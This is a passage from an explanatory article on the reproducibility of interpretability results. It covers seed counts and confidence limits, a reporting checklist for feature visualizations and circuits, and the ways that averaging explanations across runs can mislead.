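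The clock faces would be useful because they suggest that the unit may respond to any round shape with lines meeting at the center. The researcher could test this with photographs of wheels, clocks and other round objects. Trying three strengths of a smoothness penalty as well would require three separate plans of 90 runs each. This is practical for a few important units but not for every unit in a network.

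### How many seeds are enough?

The 80 pictures come from only five starting images, so they are not 80 independent tests of how the starting image affects the result. The researcher would need to run the method from new starting images to estimate how often a new one gives a different answer.

If a fraction d of all runs would disagree with the conclusion, the chance that n independent runs all agree with it is (1 − d)ⁿ. With nine runs and d = 0.28, this is about 0.05. So even if all nine runs agree, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 28 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

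| Independent runs, all in agreement | Highest disagreement rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A single disagreement weakens the evidence considerably. With one in 20 runs, the limit rises from 14 to 22 percent.

The researcher could also do 59 runs, each with a new seed and a randomly chosen combination of the other settings. This takes fewer runs than the full plan, and if all 59 converge and agree, it is likely that fewer than 5 percent of all such runs would disagree. If clock faces appear in a fifth of all such runs, the 59 would almost certainly include some. The full plan is better for finding which setting causes any disagreement.

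For sparse autoencoders, every new seed requires another training run, so using 59 seeds is often impractical. A researcher who can train only three should state the limit of 63 percent instead of calling a feature that appears in all three "stable".

### What to report

Incomplete reporting makes it hard to resolve contradictions between studies. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

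A short checklist would cover most of what a reader needs to judge a result's dependence on its settings:

| Item | Example for the wheel unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of convergence | 10 of 90 runs failed, all with the smallest step size and fewest steps | An unfinished search partly shows its starting point |
| Spread across seeds | With gradient ascent, two of five seeds gave clock faces | An average can hide a second answer |
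| Ranges tried | All step sizes, step counts and optimizers; one initialization scale | Agreement covers only the settings that varied |
| How the researcher selected the result shown | The picture from seed 1, chosen before the runs | The best of many pictures can look convincing by chance |
| Null comparison | The same plan on networks with random weights and on other units | The method may produce similar pictures whatever the network has learned |

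The spread should cover the explanation itself, not only its benchmark score, and it needs a standard for comparison. A fixed threshold, such as the Jaccard index of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest for circuits, is simple but can be too strict for one task and too lenient for another. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) instead sets the threshold by comparison with randomized explanations, then measures the share of rerun pairs that differ by more than that. It also distinguishes the seed used to train the model from the seed used to compute the explanation, which would have helped in the speech experiment described earlier.

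Méloux and colleagues want researchers to disclose when a finding appears only under certain settings. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting fragile findings alongside robust ones, and all metrics rather than only the favorable ones. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. A researcher could complete all five rows and still have chosen the wrong unit or a misleading objective. Lan and colleagues therefore see guidelines as minimum requirements, which the field should revise as it learns which checks catch real errors.

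### When averaging helps and when it misleads

Averaging reduces random error when independent runs scatter around one answer, as SmoothGrad's gradients do across noisy copies of an input. But if the runs fall into groups with different answers, the average may match none of them.

Suppose a network can recognize a cat from either its head or its tail, and a learned mask keeps the head in half of the runs and the tail in the other half. The average mask highlights both at half strength, so a reader may conclude that the network needs both parts when either would be enough. Averaging directions can be even worse. If two contrast-consistent search probes point in opposite directions, their average is close to zero even if each separates the statements well.

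Voting can fail in the same way. In the earlier example with the redundant components A and B, suppose a circuit search returns each in half of its runs. A rule that keeps only components found in at least 90 percent of runs would discard both, leaving a circuit that can't perform the behavior.

Before averaging explanations from several runs, a user can compare them in pairs to see whether they form clear groups. If similarity is high within each group and low between groups, the user should average within each group and report how many runs it contains. Each average also needs its own faithfulness test, because no run produced that explanation.

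Sometimes the explanations change gradually and form no clear groups. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) studied all the explanations that one training procedure can produce. As the penalty strength in training changed, the explanations followed a continuous path, with a consistent set of explanations at each end and a narrow transition between them. An average over the whole path would depend on how many penalty values the researcher happened to try on each side of the transition. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing an explanation from each end and reporting the penalty strength at which the transition occurs.
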